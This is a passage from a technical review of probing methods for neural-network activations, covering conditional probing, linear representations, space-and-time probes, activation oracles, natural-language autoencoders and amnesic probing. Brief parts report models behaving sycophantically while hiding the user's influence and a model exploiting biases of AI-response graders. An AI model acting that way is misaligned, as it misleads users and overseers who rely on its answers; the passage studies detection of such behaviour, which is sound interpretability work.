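In conditional probing, the activations only have to supply what the baseline lacks. With linear probes on ELMo and the word vectors as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the second layer's apparent deficit therefore came from information that was already in the word vectors and had become harder to read. In RoBERTa, a later version of BERT, the part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also stayed readable into much deeper layers than subtraction had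 suggested.

In theory, conditional probing can't give a lower value than subtraction, because a probe with both inputs can ignore the baseline. For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, however, conditional probing gave 0.17 bits and subtraction gave 0.18. This can only come from imperfect training or too little data, and it gives some idea of how reliable differences of 0.01 are. Researchers still have to choose the baseline and the family of probes.

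### A probe shaped like part of the network

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) measure how much information a network component could extract from its input by using a family of probes with exactly the same architecture as that component. The probes have new weights, so they aren't limited to what the existing component does.

They tested this on attention heads, the only parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens. A head multiplies the activations rᵢ and rⱼ at two words by matrices K and Q, and scores the pair by the dot product (K rᵢ) · (Q rⱼ). It then turns each word's scores into weights that add up to 1. The probe computes weights the same way, then gives each possible dependency tree a probability proportional to the product of the weights along its links. Training adjusts K and Q to make the correct trees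 probable.

An English sentence carries an average of about 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree, according to an estimate made with a large neural network. For each of three models, the table shows the most information that the attention probe extracted from any layer.

| Model | Best layer | Bits extracted | Share of 31.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 7 | 28.0 | 90% |
| ALBERT | 7 | 27.7 | 89% |
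| RoBERTa | 9 | 25.5 | 82% |

An attention probe extracted far less syntactic information from an untrained transformer than from a trained one, although the untrained network almost certainly keeps all the information in the sentence. Training had therefore put syntax into a form that an attention head could extract. When Pimentel and colleagues forced K and Q to be equal, which makes the probe resemble some earlier probes for syntax, it extracted at most 23 bits in English, so the earlier design had underestimated how much information was available.

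They then put the weights that BERT's own attention heads compute into the same formula. None of the heads produced anything close to a dependency tree. A head of this form could extract most of the syntax, but no single head in BERT seems to. Several heads might still extract it together.

### Is linear the right limit?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue for linear probes from the structure of transformers. At the output, a transformer multiplies its last activations by an unembedding matrix to get a score for each possible next token. Attention heads also apply linear maps to the information they move. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature a linear map can recover in every context must lie in a subspace that is the same for all contexts. But the theorem assumes that a linear map can recover the feature, so it can't show that a network's features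 are generally linearly recoverable.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide in clock arithmetic with 97 numbers, and replaced its linear output layer with a small non-linear network. In some runs the model reached about 95% accuracy while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. In other runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. The non-linear output network could decode either arrangement, so nothing forced the model to learn the one that a linear probe can decode.

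This suggests that probes should be limited to linear functions at the last layer of an ordinary transformer, where the next step is linear. In the middle of the network, the next step may be an attention head, which multiplies activations together, or a block that takes weighted sums, applies a non-linear function and takes weighted sums again. The small network that computes b from z₁ and z₂ has the same form as such a block. A middle layer could therefore hold the two coins as z₁ and z₂, and the next block could compute b in one step, even though a linear probe for b would find nothing.

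Some networks store information in ways that linear methods miss. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks to read a sequence of up to nine symbols and then repeat it. The smallest networks stored each symbol at a different scale, much as the number 0.372 stores three digits. The second symbol has no direction of its own, and reading it requires subtracting the first, just as reading the 7 requires subtracting the 0.3. To test how the symbols were stored, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace some of them inside the network and checked whether it repeated the altered sequence.

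| Units in the network | Replacement in separate linear subspaces | Replacement by scale |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 94% |

The networks with 48 and 64 units repeated 95% and 97% of sequences correctly, so they clearly stored the symbols. The larger networks gave each position its own subspace, which they had room to do.

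Other supposed counterexamples are weaker. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, and a linear probe can read both coordinates or pick out any of the seven days. The paper itself calls the feature linear in this sense.

They also reported that positions between two days represent times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B and found seven separate states instead of a continuous ring. Neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, but mentioning a time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3°, and irrelevant words such as "very rainy" moved them about as far. Pushing the activations around the ring hardly changed the hour the model predicted. The time was easy to read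 from a different direction, nearly at right angles to the plane of the circle. A person looking at the circle could easily infer information from its shape that the model doesn't use.

It is hard to say how common non-linear features are in large language models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested a series of decoders on 72 model-task pairs. The model's own unembedding matrix, applied to earlier layers, could decode the answer in 61 of them. One more pair needed a correction to the scale and offset of each activation, five needed a non-linear probe, and none of the decoders worked on the remaining five. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly defines a "probe gap" as the accuracy of the unembedding matrix when a non-linear correction is applied first, minus its accuracy without the correction.

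The difference could arise even if the information is encoded linearly, although both papers describe it as information in non-linear form. A property can lie along a direction that the unembedding matrix doesn't use. Rescaling each activation can't rotate that direction into one the matrix does use, but a linear probe trained to detect the property could find it. A fairer test of non-linear encoding would compare the non-linear probe with an unrestricted linear one.

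Lee and colleagues separate two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version, that networks represent all their features linearly, is false if small recurrent networks count. The weak version, that they represent some features linearly, is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict it. They also find that the main proofs that training favours linear features apply only to the last layer, although researchers usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. Whether a relation is represented linearly may also depend on its frequency in the training data. An earlier study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B found linear maps for relations whose terms often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

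Lee and colleagues' own definition also requires that some weighted sum predict the property with an average loss no greater than a tolerance, ε.

### Choosing the reader

All of these measures test whether information is represented for a particular reader, so their results mean little without an explanation of why that reader matters.

If the question is what a network makes explicit for its own later computation, the best-justified reader is the next component. The network's design then determines what the reader can compute, so the researcher can't adjust it to get a preferred result. The researcher still has to specify the component, because in a transformer several attention heads and a non-linear block may all read the same activations, and later layers often can too. Because the probe learns its weights from labels, it measures what the component could extract with ideal weights,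 which can be far from what the existing weights extract, as in BERT's attention heads.

A linear probe is still a sensible first test, because most components of a transformer could use the information it finds. If the probe fails, that rules out linear extraction, but a nonlinear method might still recover the information.

The appropriate reader depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to detect lies in a model's activations, and has only 200 labelled examples, needs to know how well a detector can learn from that many. For this purpose, a learning curve is more informative than the design of the next layer.

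## Could the decoded property come from somewhere other than the network's computation?

A linear probe may succeed even when the network's computation contributed little to the result. The input words may already carry the property, or the probe may read a different property that usually accompanies it. If the probe is itself a language model, it may have learned the answer before it received any activations.

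### A map of the world from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to look for information about location and date in Llama-2, a family of language models. They collected the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures, along with places in the United States and New York, artworks and news headlines. They ran each name or headline through the model, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained probes to predict where a place is, when a person died, or when an artwork was released or a headline published.

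The probes were scored on new names by R², the share of the variance in the true values that their predictions explain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Model | World | United States | New York | Historical figures | Artworks | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
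| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Non-linear probes performed barely better than linear ones. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models learn linear representations of space and time, and not just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". They call these representations basic ingredients of a world model.

They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose a layer has one activation per country, which is 1 if the place is in that country and 0 otherwise. This layer contains no map. But a probe for longitude could weight Portugal's activation by −8, Germany's by 10 and Japan's by 138, roughly the longitudes of their centres. It would then put every city in the right country, using geography learned from its labelled examples.

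Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. A probe that relied on separate country activations would have no useful weight for the missing country. They measured the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Chance performance gives an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, leaving out a place's country raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own, which the probe converts into latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that activations for larger regions that cross borders could produce the same result.

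### The same probes on word vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same probes on static word vectors, without a language model. Each word has one fixed vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. A name's vector is the average of its words' vectors, so no network processes the name. Places in the same region tend to be described with similar words about language, weather and institutions, which might be enough for a probe to locate them roughly.

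With three sets of word vectors, R² was 0.50–0.59 for coordinates and 0.42–0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.88–0.91 and 0.79–0.84 for Llama-2. Barenholtz also looked for the words whose vectors were most similar to those of places further east or west, and found British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" for the east and the names of American universities for the west.

Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore added a vector for each Wikipedia article, trained to predict the words around links to that article. These vectors are also static, but each belongs to one identified place or person. The table covers the test items that have such a vector and gives R² separately for latitude and longitude.

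| Input to the probe | R², places | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia word vectors, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
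| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

On year of death, the article vectors did about as well as Llama-2-7B. On places, they matched the R² of Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, but their median error was twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few predictions on the wrong continent can lower it a lot even when many others are precise. R² therefore understates how well the language models locate a typical place.

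### Countries, centuries and continents

A high R² is also weak evidence that a probe has found a map rather than a list of countries. Barenholtz calculated the score of an oracle that receives only a place's true country and guesses the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Its R² is 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than Llama-2's, even though it puts Los Angeles and New York at the same point. A similar oracle for historical figures, which guesses the average year of death for the person's century, has an R² of 1.00 after rounding. The figures died over a span of nearly 2,800 years, so errors of a few decades barely lower R².

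A stricter test is whether a probe can order places within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. The country oracle scores 0 on this test and a perfect map scores 1. Llama-2-7B scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, and GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. For dates within a century, no correlation was above 0.14.

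These correlations probably understate what Llama-2's activations contain, because a probe trained on the whole world reduces its error most by getting the country right. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Also removing what static word vectors could still predict lowered them to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2's activations therefore contain a fair amount of information about position within a country that a linear map can't get from the word vectors.

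In another test, Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time. Every probe then did worse than guessing the average. Llama-2's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and its median longitude error for the Americas was more than 150 degrees. Leaving out long periods of history instead gave an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia, and below zero for the static vectors.

The failure on continents is weaker evidence against a map than it may seem. Suppose a layer has both a general direction for longitude and many clues about particular countries. A probe trained without any American places can get a low error by combining the two, and nothing in its training favours the general direction. When the probe is then tested on American places, the weights on the country clues can cause large errors.

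The network's computation does contribute to the result. Before its layers process a name, Llama-2 has only a fixed vector for each token. Decoding from the average of these vectors gives an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, and both rise to 0.88 by layer 24. Much of the improvement comes from working out which place the name refers to, and so which country it is in. The article vectors didn't require this step, because Barenholtz matched each name to its article.

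Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack world models. Llama-2's lead over the word vectors could come from richer word associations or from something of a different kind, and the comparison can't show which. Some definitions of a world model would exclude any part of the map that is already in the data. By the linear criterion, however, both Llama-2 and the word vectors make rough location explicit. The comparison also doesn't affect evidence from interventions, such as Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that changing one neuron in Llama-2-7B could change the decade the model assigned to a song.

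The same baseline is relevant to claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues reported in 2026 that activations from 25 language models distinguish sentences about pain from similar sentences without it, with an AUROC of 0.91–1.00 on the main set of sentences. Averaged word vectors reached 0.85–0.88. The word vectors did much worse at distinguishing pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66–0.71), which all the language models could do. In a test with stories about twelve emotions, word vectors picked the right emotion for 41–51% of stories, although the stories were not supposed to name the emotion or use a synonym. A story about grief can avoid the word "grief" and still share much of its vocabulary with other stories about grief.

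### Properties that go together

A probe for longitude can succeed by reading the country because the two are correlated. Grammar raises the same problem, because a probe can tag most words just by identifying them. Conditional probing handles this by giving the probe the word as well. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, instead reverse the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from a list of properties, in three steps:

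1. Fit a linear regression that predicts a layer's activations from all the properties together, and record the share of variance it leaves unexplained.
2. Remove one property and fit the regression again.
3. Take the increase in unexplained variance as the contribution of that property beyond the others.

If a layer only identified words, an ordinary probe could still read the part of speech from it, but the part of speech would add nothing to this regression once the word was included. Shen and colleagues found that in BERT, removing the syntactic properties increased the unexplained variance even though word vectors remained in the regression. Removing the word vectors increased it more. They conclude that word identity alone doesn't explain why probes can decode syntax from BERT.

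However, their set of syntactic properties includes the word's position in the sentence and the number of words in the sentence, as well as parts of speech and dependency labels. BERT receives each token's position as input, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax could come from position. The word vectors are also static, so the syntactic properties may get credit for other effects of context.

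Encoding probes and ordinary probes can give very different results. Shen and colleagues studied wav2vec2, a model trained on recordings of speech. At the best layer for each task, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity to the encoding probe's reconstruction of the activations. They then trained the model further to identify speakers. In the top layers of this version, the encoding probe explained almost nothing without the speaker's identity, and removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. An ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from those layers more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

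A property can matter to the network even if it contributes little to the variance. Suppose a layer has one activation that is 10 for one speaker and −10 for another, and a second that is 0.1 for vowels and −0.1 for consonants. A linear probe can read both without error. Removing speaker identity from the encoding probe's inputs leaves 99.99% of the variance unexplained, while removing the vowel–consonant distinction leaves 0.01%. But the next layer could multiply the second activation by 100, making it as large as the first. Like ordinary probes, encoding probes find associations and can't show what the network uses.

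### Readers that already have the answer

An untrained linear probe contains no facts about the world, so whatever it learns must come from the activations and the labels. This isn't true of a newer kind of probe, in which one language model, the reader, describes the activations of another, the target. Researchers insert the target's activations into the reader in place of some of the reader's own, and ask a question such as "What is the name of the city?", which the reader answers in ordinary language. Researchers don't have to train a separate probe for each property, but the reader may be as capable as the target and have learned the same facts.

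*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests two such methods. Patchscopes uses an ordinary language model as the reader, while LIT first trains the reader to answer questions about activations. The test questions covered six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the same model the question and the target's input text, but not the activations.

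| Model used as target and reader | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither method did better on average than the text-only baseline, so these questions can test whether the activations still identify the input, but not whether the target model has added anything to it. To check that a reader could answer the questions by recovering the input, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from one layer's activations. When Llama answered from the reconstructed text, its average accuracy was again 0.64.

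Li and colleagues then tested LIT on facts that only the target had learned. They wrote biographies of invented people and interviews with them, and trained the target, but not the reader, on these texts. In the first version, each person's details fitted their name, so someone with a typically Italian name would come from Italy. In the second, they shuffled the details among the people. In the third, they invented the details as well. LIT gave the right country for 72% of people in the first version, 3% in the second and none in the third.

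The second version is the most informative, because the reader did badly even though the answers were ordinary words. The reader's answers agreed better with the original details, which one could guess from the names, than with the shuffled details the target had learned. The score of zero on the third version is not surprising, since that version requires the reader to produce made-up words it has never encountered.

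Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the reader on the invented people but not the target. LIT's accuracy was 12–45% across the six kinds of detail, although the target had no such facts in its activations. Some of this accuracy could come from guessing, since a reader that has learned the possible answers can choose from a limited list. But the reader's output did not indicate that the target lacked the facts.

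A control task with random labels would not detect this problem. The reader's own knowledge doesn't help it predict random labels, so it could do well on the real task and badly on the control, and appear highly selective. A better control is to ask the reader the same questions without giving it the activations.

### Activation oracles

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers, which they call activation oracles, on a wider range of tasks and found that the readers could also answer questions unlike those in their training. In one example, the target had learned to play Taboo, a word game in which it gives hints about a secret word without saying it. The reader named both the game and the word.

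Later tests were less encouraging. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (ICML 2026) points out that an oracle is trained mostly to predict the words near an activation. It can therefore answer many questions by working out the nearby text and paraphrasing it, which the paper calls text inversion. On three tasks where text inversion could not help, the oracles performed at or near chance. An earlier account, *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026), details the experiments, which used the language model Qwen 3 32B as the target.

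- In the arithmetic task, the oracle had to predict the target's answer to a problem before the target wrote it. It gave the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8,369.
- In the sycophancy task, a hint about the user's preference made the target change its answer, and the target then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle distinguished these responses from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.60.
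- In the missing-information task, the target received either a complete problem or one that lacked a necessary number. The oracle read activations at phrases that occurred in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". It gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 pairs.

The last design is the most convincing, because the words at the probed position are identical and only the earlier context differs. The other two have weaknesses. Jakkli and colleagues didn't check whether the right number ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, and the sycophancy test had only ten prompts with a hint and ten without. A conventional probe scored 0.77 on the same activations, but they tested it on its own training data.

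The oracles did detect something beyond the text in another experiment. Jakkli and colleagues added a vector for "pirate" to the target's activations at a strength too low to noticeably change what it wrote. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the text did not. But when they asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. It had started as a copy of Qwen 3, so it already had the relevant facts.

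Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) replied in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that the poor result on sycophancy was largely due to poor calibration. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83. A bias towards "No" explains low accuracy, but not the AUROC of 0.60 in the earlier test, because AUROC already allows for such a bias. Differences between the two tasks may explain the gap in AUROC.

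Bauer and colleagues also tried to make text inversion less useful in training. A language model split the target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle then had to answer it from the activations of the first part. With this and other changes, the average score on their new set of tests, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.24 to 0.44. The oracles still often invented details. On the secret-word task, 47% of single answers were right. When the researchers asked ten times and kept only answers on which at least eight samples agreed, 94% were right, but only 19% of cases met that threshold.

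Agreement among samples is a good sign in that task because the oracle has no other source for the secret word. It would be less reassuring for a question about censored history, where an oracle could consistently produce the same answer from its own training.

### Descriptions that can rebuild the activations

One way to tie a description more closely to the activations is to require that they can be reconstructed from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a target model to describe an activation vector and another to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewarded the pair for low reconstruction error, and the final versions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

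A good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is about the network's computation, because a description that repeated the prompt would also score highly. The second copy contains the target's layers up to the one under study, so it could reproduce the activations quite well from the original prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limited descriptions to fewer than 500 tokens and trained on longer prompts, which rules out repeating the whole prompt, but the descriptions still sometimes quoted sentences from it. They also note that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to measure how informative the descriptions are.

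The descriptions also contain many false claims about the prompt. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why reconstruction doesn't remove such errors. In all 320 comparisons, the method ranked the true description of an activation vector above descriptions of other vectors. But when one claim in the description was made false, it still picked out the right vector 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. Training rewards whatever distinguishes one activation vector from another, and a false detail in an otherwise accurate description hardly affects how well it does this.

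It may even encourage extra details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, but Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's alternative rewards a description for specifying the range of activations that would fit it, instead of a single best guess. This method kept the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported details.

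Another check is to use a simpler reader. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) counts the content of a description as decodable only if a newly trained linear probe can also read it from the activations. Such a probe contains no facts of its own, but it can still use word statistics and correlated properties.

Whether the describing model's own knowledge is a problem depends on the purpose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their method to an AI agent that had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The odd model had been trained on documents about a fictional research paper, which listed biases shared by the systems that grade AI responses, and it was exploiting those biases. The describing model started as a copy of the odd model, so it had learned from the same documents. Its descriptions mentioned the biases, and sometimes the fictional research itself, although its later training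 data contained neither. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the odd model learned, but it is a serious problem for a claim about what a particular set of activations contains. Testing that claim would require asking the describing model for the same explanation without the activations.

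## Does the network use what a probe can read?

A probe may read a property that the network itself computes but does not use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested how easily this happens by training networks on tasks for which a property was useless and then probing for that property.

### Properties the task doesn't need

The networks were trained on natural language inference, which means classifying whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. One such pair is "the man slept on a bench" and "the man was awake". From a collection of about 393,000 pairs, Ravichander and colleagues selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a network classify the pairs. They trained networks on this set and, for comparison, trained the same kinds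 of network on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment with pairs whose subjects were all singular, and again with pairs whose objects were all singular.

They then trained a probe with 200 hidden units to predict tense or number from each network's activations for a sentence. The words that indicated the tense or number in the test sentences didn't appear in the probe's training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. Guessing would score 50%.

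| Network | Tense, mixed | Tense, constant | Subject number, mixed | Subject number, constant | Object number, mixed | Object number, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average over words | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, last word | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Training on mixed data never raised the probe's accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with, which already reflect tense. When the averaging LSTM started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even with random word vectors, accuracy was almost the same whether tense varied in the training data (63.8%) or not (63.1%).

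The selection of past-tense pairs relied on an automatic parser whose tense labels agreed with those in the probing data only 89% of the time, so some variation in tense probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each input was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the right answer was "yes" if both strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. When they gave the network fewer activations, it stayed just as accurate on its own task, while the probe became worse at detecting the c. This suggests that a network with spare capacity tends to keep information its task doesn't require.

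### Removing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the network's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT's last layer, in three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations so that every weighted sum the probe uses becomes zero.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

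They then passed the altered activations to BERT's output step, which predicts the word at each position. BERT normally predicted 94% of the words correctly, because each word was in its input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions from the 768 available.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
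|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Types of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, but removing this information did not lower the network's own accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it by 32 points, compared with 4 for removing random directions. To check that the missing part-of-speech information caused the drop, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct tags to the output step and retrained it, and accuracy recovered to 97.3%.

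The result for dependency labels is much weaker than it looks. Even removing 738 random directions left BERT predicting only 12.3% of words correctly, and giving the labels back brought accuracy back only to 73.8%, so the procedure must have removed a lot of other information.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property was close to zero (0.09 in absolute value). With only six properties, even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't be statistically significant, so the individual cases are better evidence than the correlation.

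Whether BERT uses a property also depends on its task. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, so that BERT had to guess it from context, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than with random directions. In the same setting, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT now predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "final" in place of "a".

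A property does not necessarily matter most in the layers where probes can read it easily. When the words were hidden, probes could read parts of speech accurately only near the end of the network, but removing part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find. When Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had evidently rebuilt the tags from information that the removal had missed. So a harmless removal in the middle of a network doesn't prove that the network ignores the property. This is less of a problem at the last layer, because the next step, like a linear probe, computes a weighted sum.

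Elazar and colleagues also say that a network can't use information that a probe fails to find. The two coins are a counterexample if the probe is a linear regression.

### Why philosophers ask for use and error

Smoke carries information about fire, but it doesn't represent fire in the way a map represents a town. Philosophers have long tried to say what is missing. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies their work to language models and proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

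1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property.

Nearly every layer of a transformer meets the first criterion for nearly every property of the prompt, so whether a layer represents a property usually depends on the second. The second criterion is needed because people talk about representations in order to explain behaviour. If removing information about phrase boundaries from a layer of BERT doesn't change the words it predicts, then saying that the layer represents phrase boundaries doesn't help explain those predictions.

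The third criterion extends this to mistakes. Suppose a language model writes "the keys is on the table". We might explain the mistake by saying the model represented "keys" as singular. This explanation only makes sense if the activations stand for "singular" even when the subject is plural, because activations that stood for whatever caused them could never be wrong.

Philosophers disagree about whether a test for representation should include misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects the third. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so criteria for identifying representations can omit misrepresentation.

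The disagreement matters less for experiments, because one intervention can test both use and error. A researcher can set the activations to "singular" while the model reads about keys, and see whether it writes "is". *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise describes probing's reliance on information rather than use as a general problem that interventions sometimes solve, as when researchers change a square of the board represented inside Othello-GPT.

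### Variables that leave little trace

Conversely, a network can depend on a property that common analyses barely detect. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes/no questions about a string of bits. One answer was a linear function of the bits and the other was highly non-linear. The network answered both questions perfectly on new strings, and computed each answer as a weighted sum of its last layer's activations. But the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance in that layer, and the non-linear one only about 5%.

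A linear probe trained on the hard answer would find it, since the network's own output step does. Methods that look for the directions with the most variance can miss it. Principal component analysis, for example, separated the inputs clearly by the easy answer and hardly at all by the hard one. Comparisons between networks were also misleading, because a network that computed both answers looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from those that computed only the hard one.

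One cause is that networks learn easy properties first, and properties learned first take up more of the variance. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Another cause is that there are several ways to compute a non-linear property. To compute a XOR b, for example, a network could subtract "a and b" from "a or b", or it could add "a but not b" and "b but not a". The first pair of values is the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second pair is the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair loses a distinction that the other keeps, so no function can convert one pair into the other, and two networks that solve the same problem perfectly can look unrelated.

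Lampinen and colleagues' extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which lets someone compute with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every step of the computation depends on the numbers, but its intermediate results look meaningless to anyone without the key. Such encryption is usually too slow to be practical, and similar limits on computation may push trained networks towards simpler codes.

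### Swapping one variable

Removing a property tests whether the network needs it. A more ambitious test is whether the network computes with the property as a proposed algorithm does. Formally, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm always has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change to the network's activations.

The standard example comes from experiments on animals and children. It shows two pairs of objects and asks whether the two pairs are alike in being the same or different:

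(x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄)

The obvious algorithm computes one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and then compares the two. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher runs it on two inputs, called the base and the source. The researcher then copies the value of one variable from the source run into the base run. This is an interchange intervention. With letters as objects, it might look like this:

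| Run | Input | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | P P Q R | yes | no | no |
| Source | S T U U | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the first variable from the source | P P Q R | no | no | yes |

Without the swap, the network answers "no" to both inputs. If it answers "yes" after the swap, it has behaved as the algorithm predicts in a situation that no single input produced.

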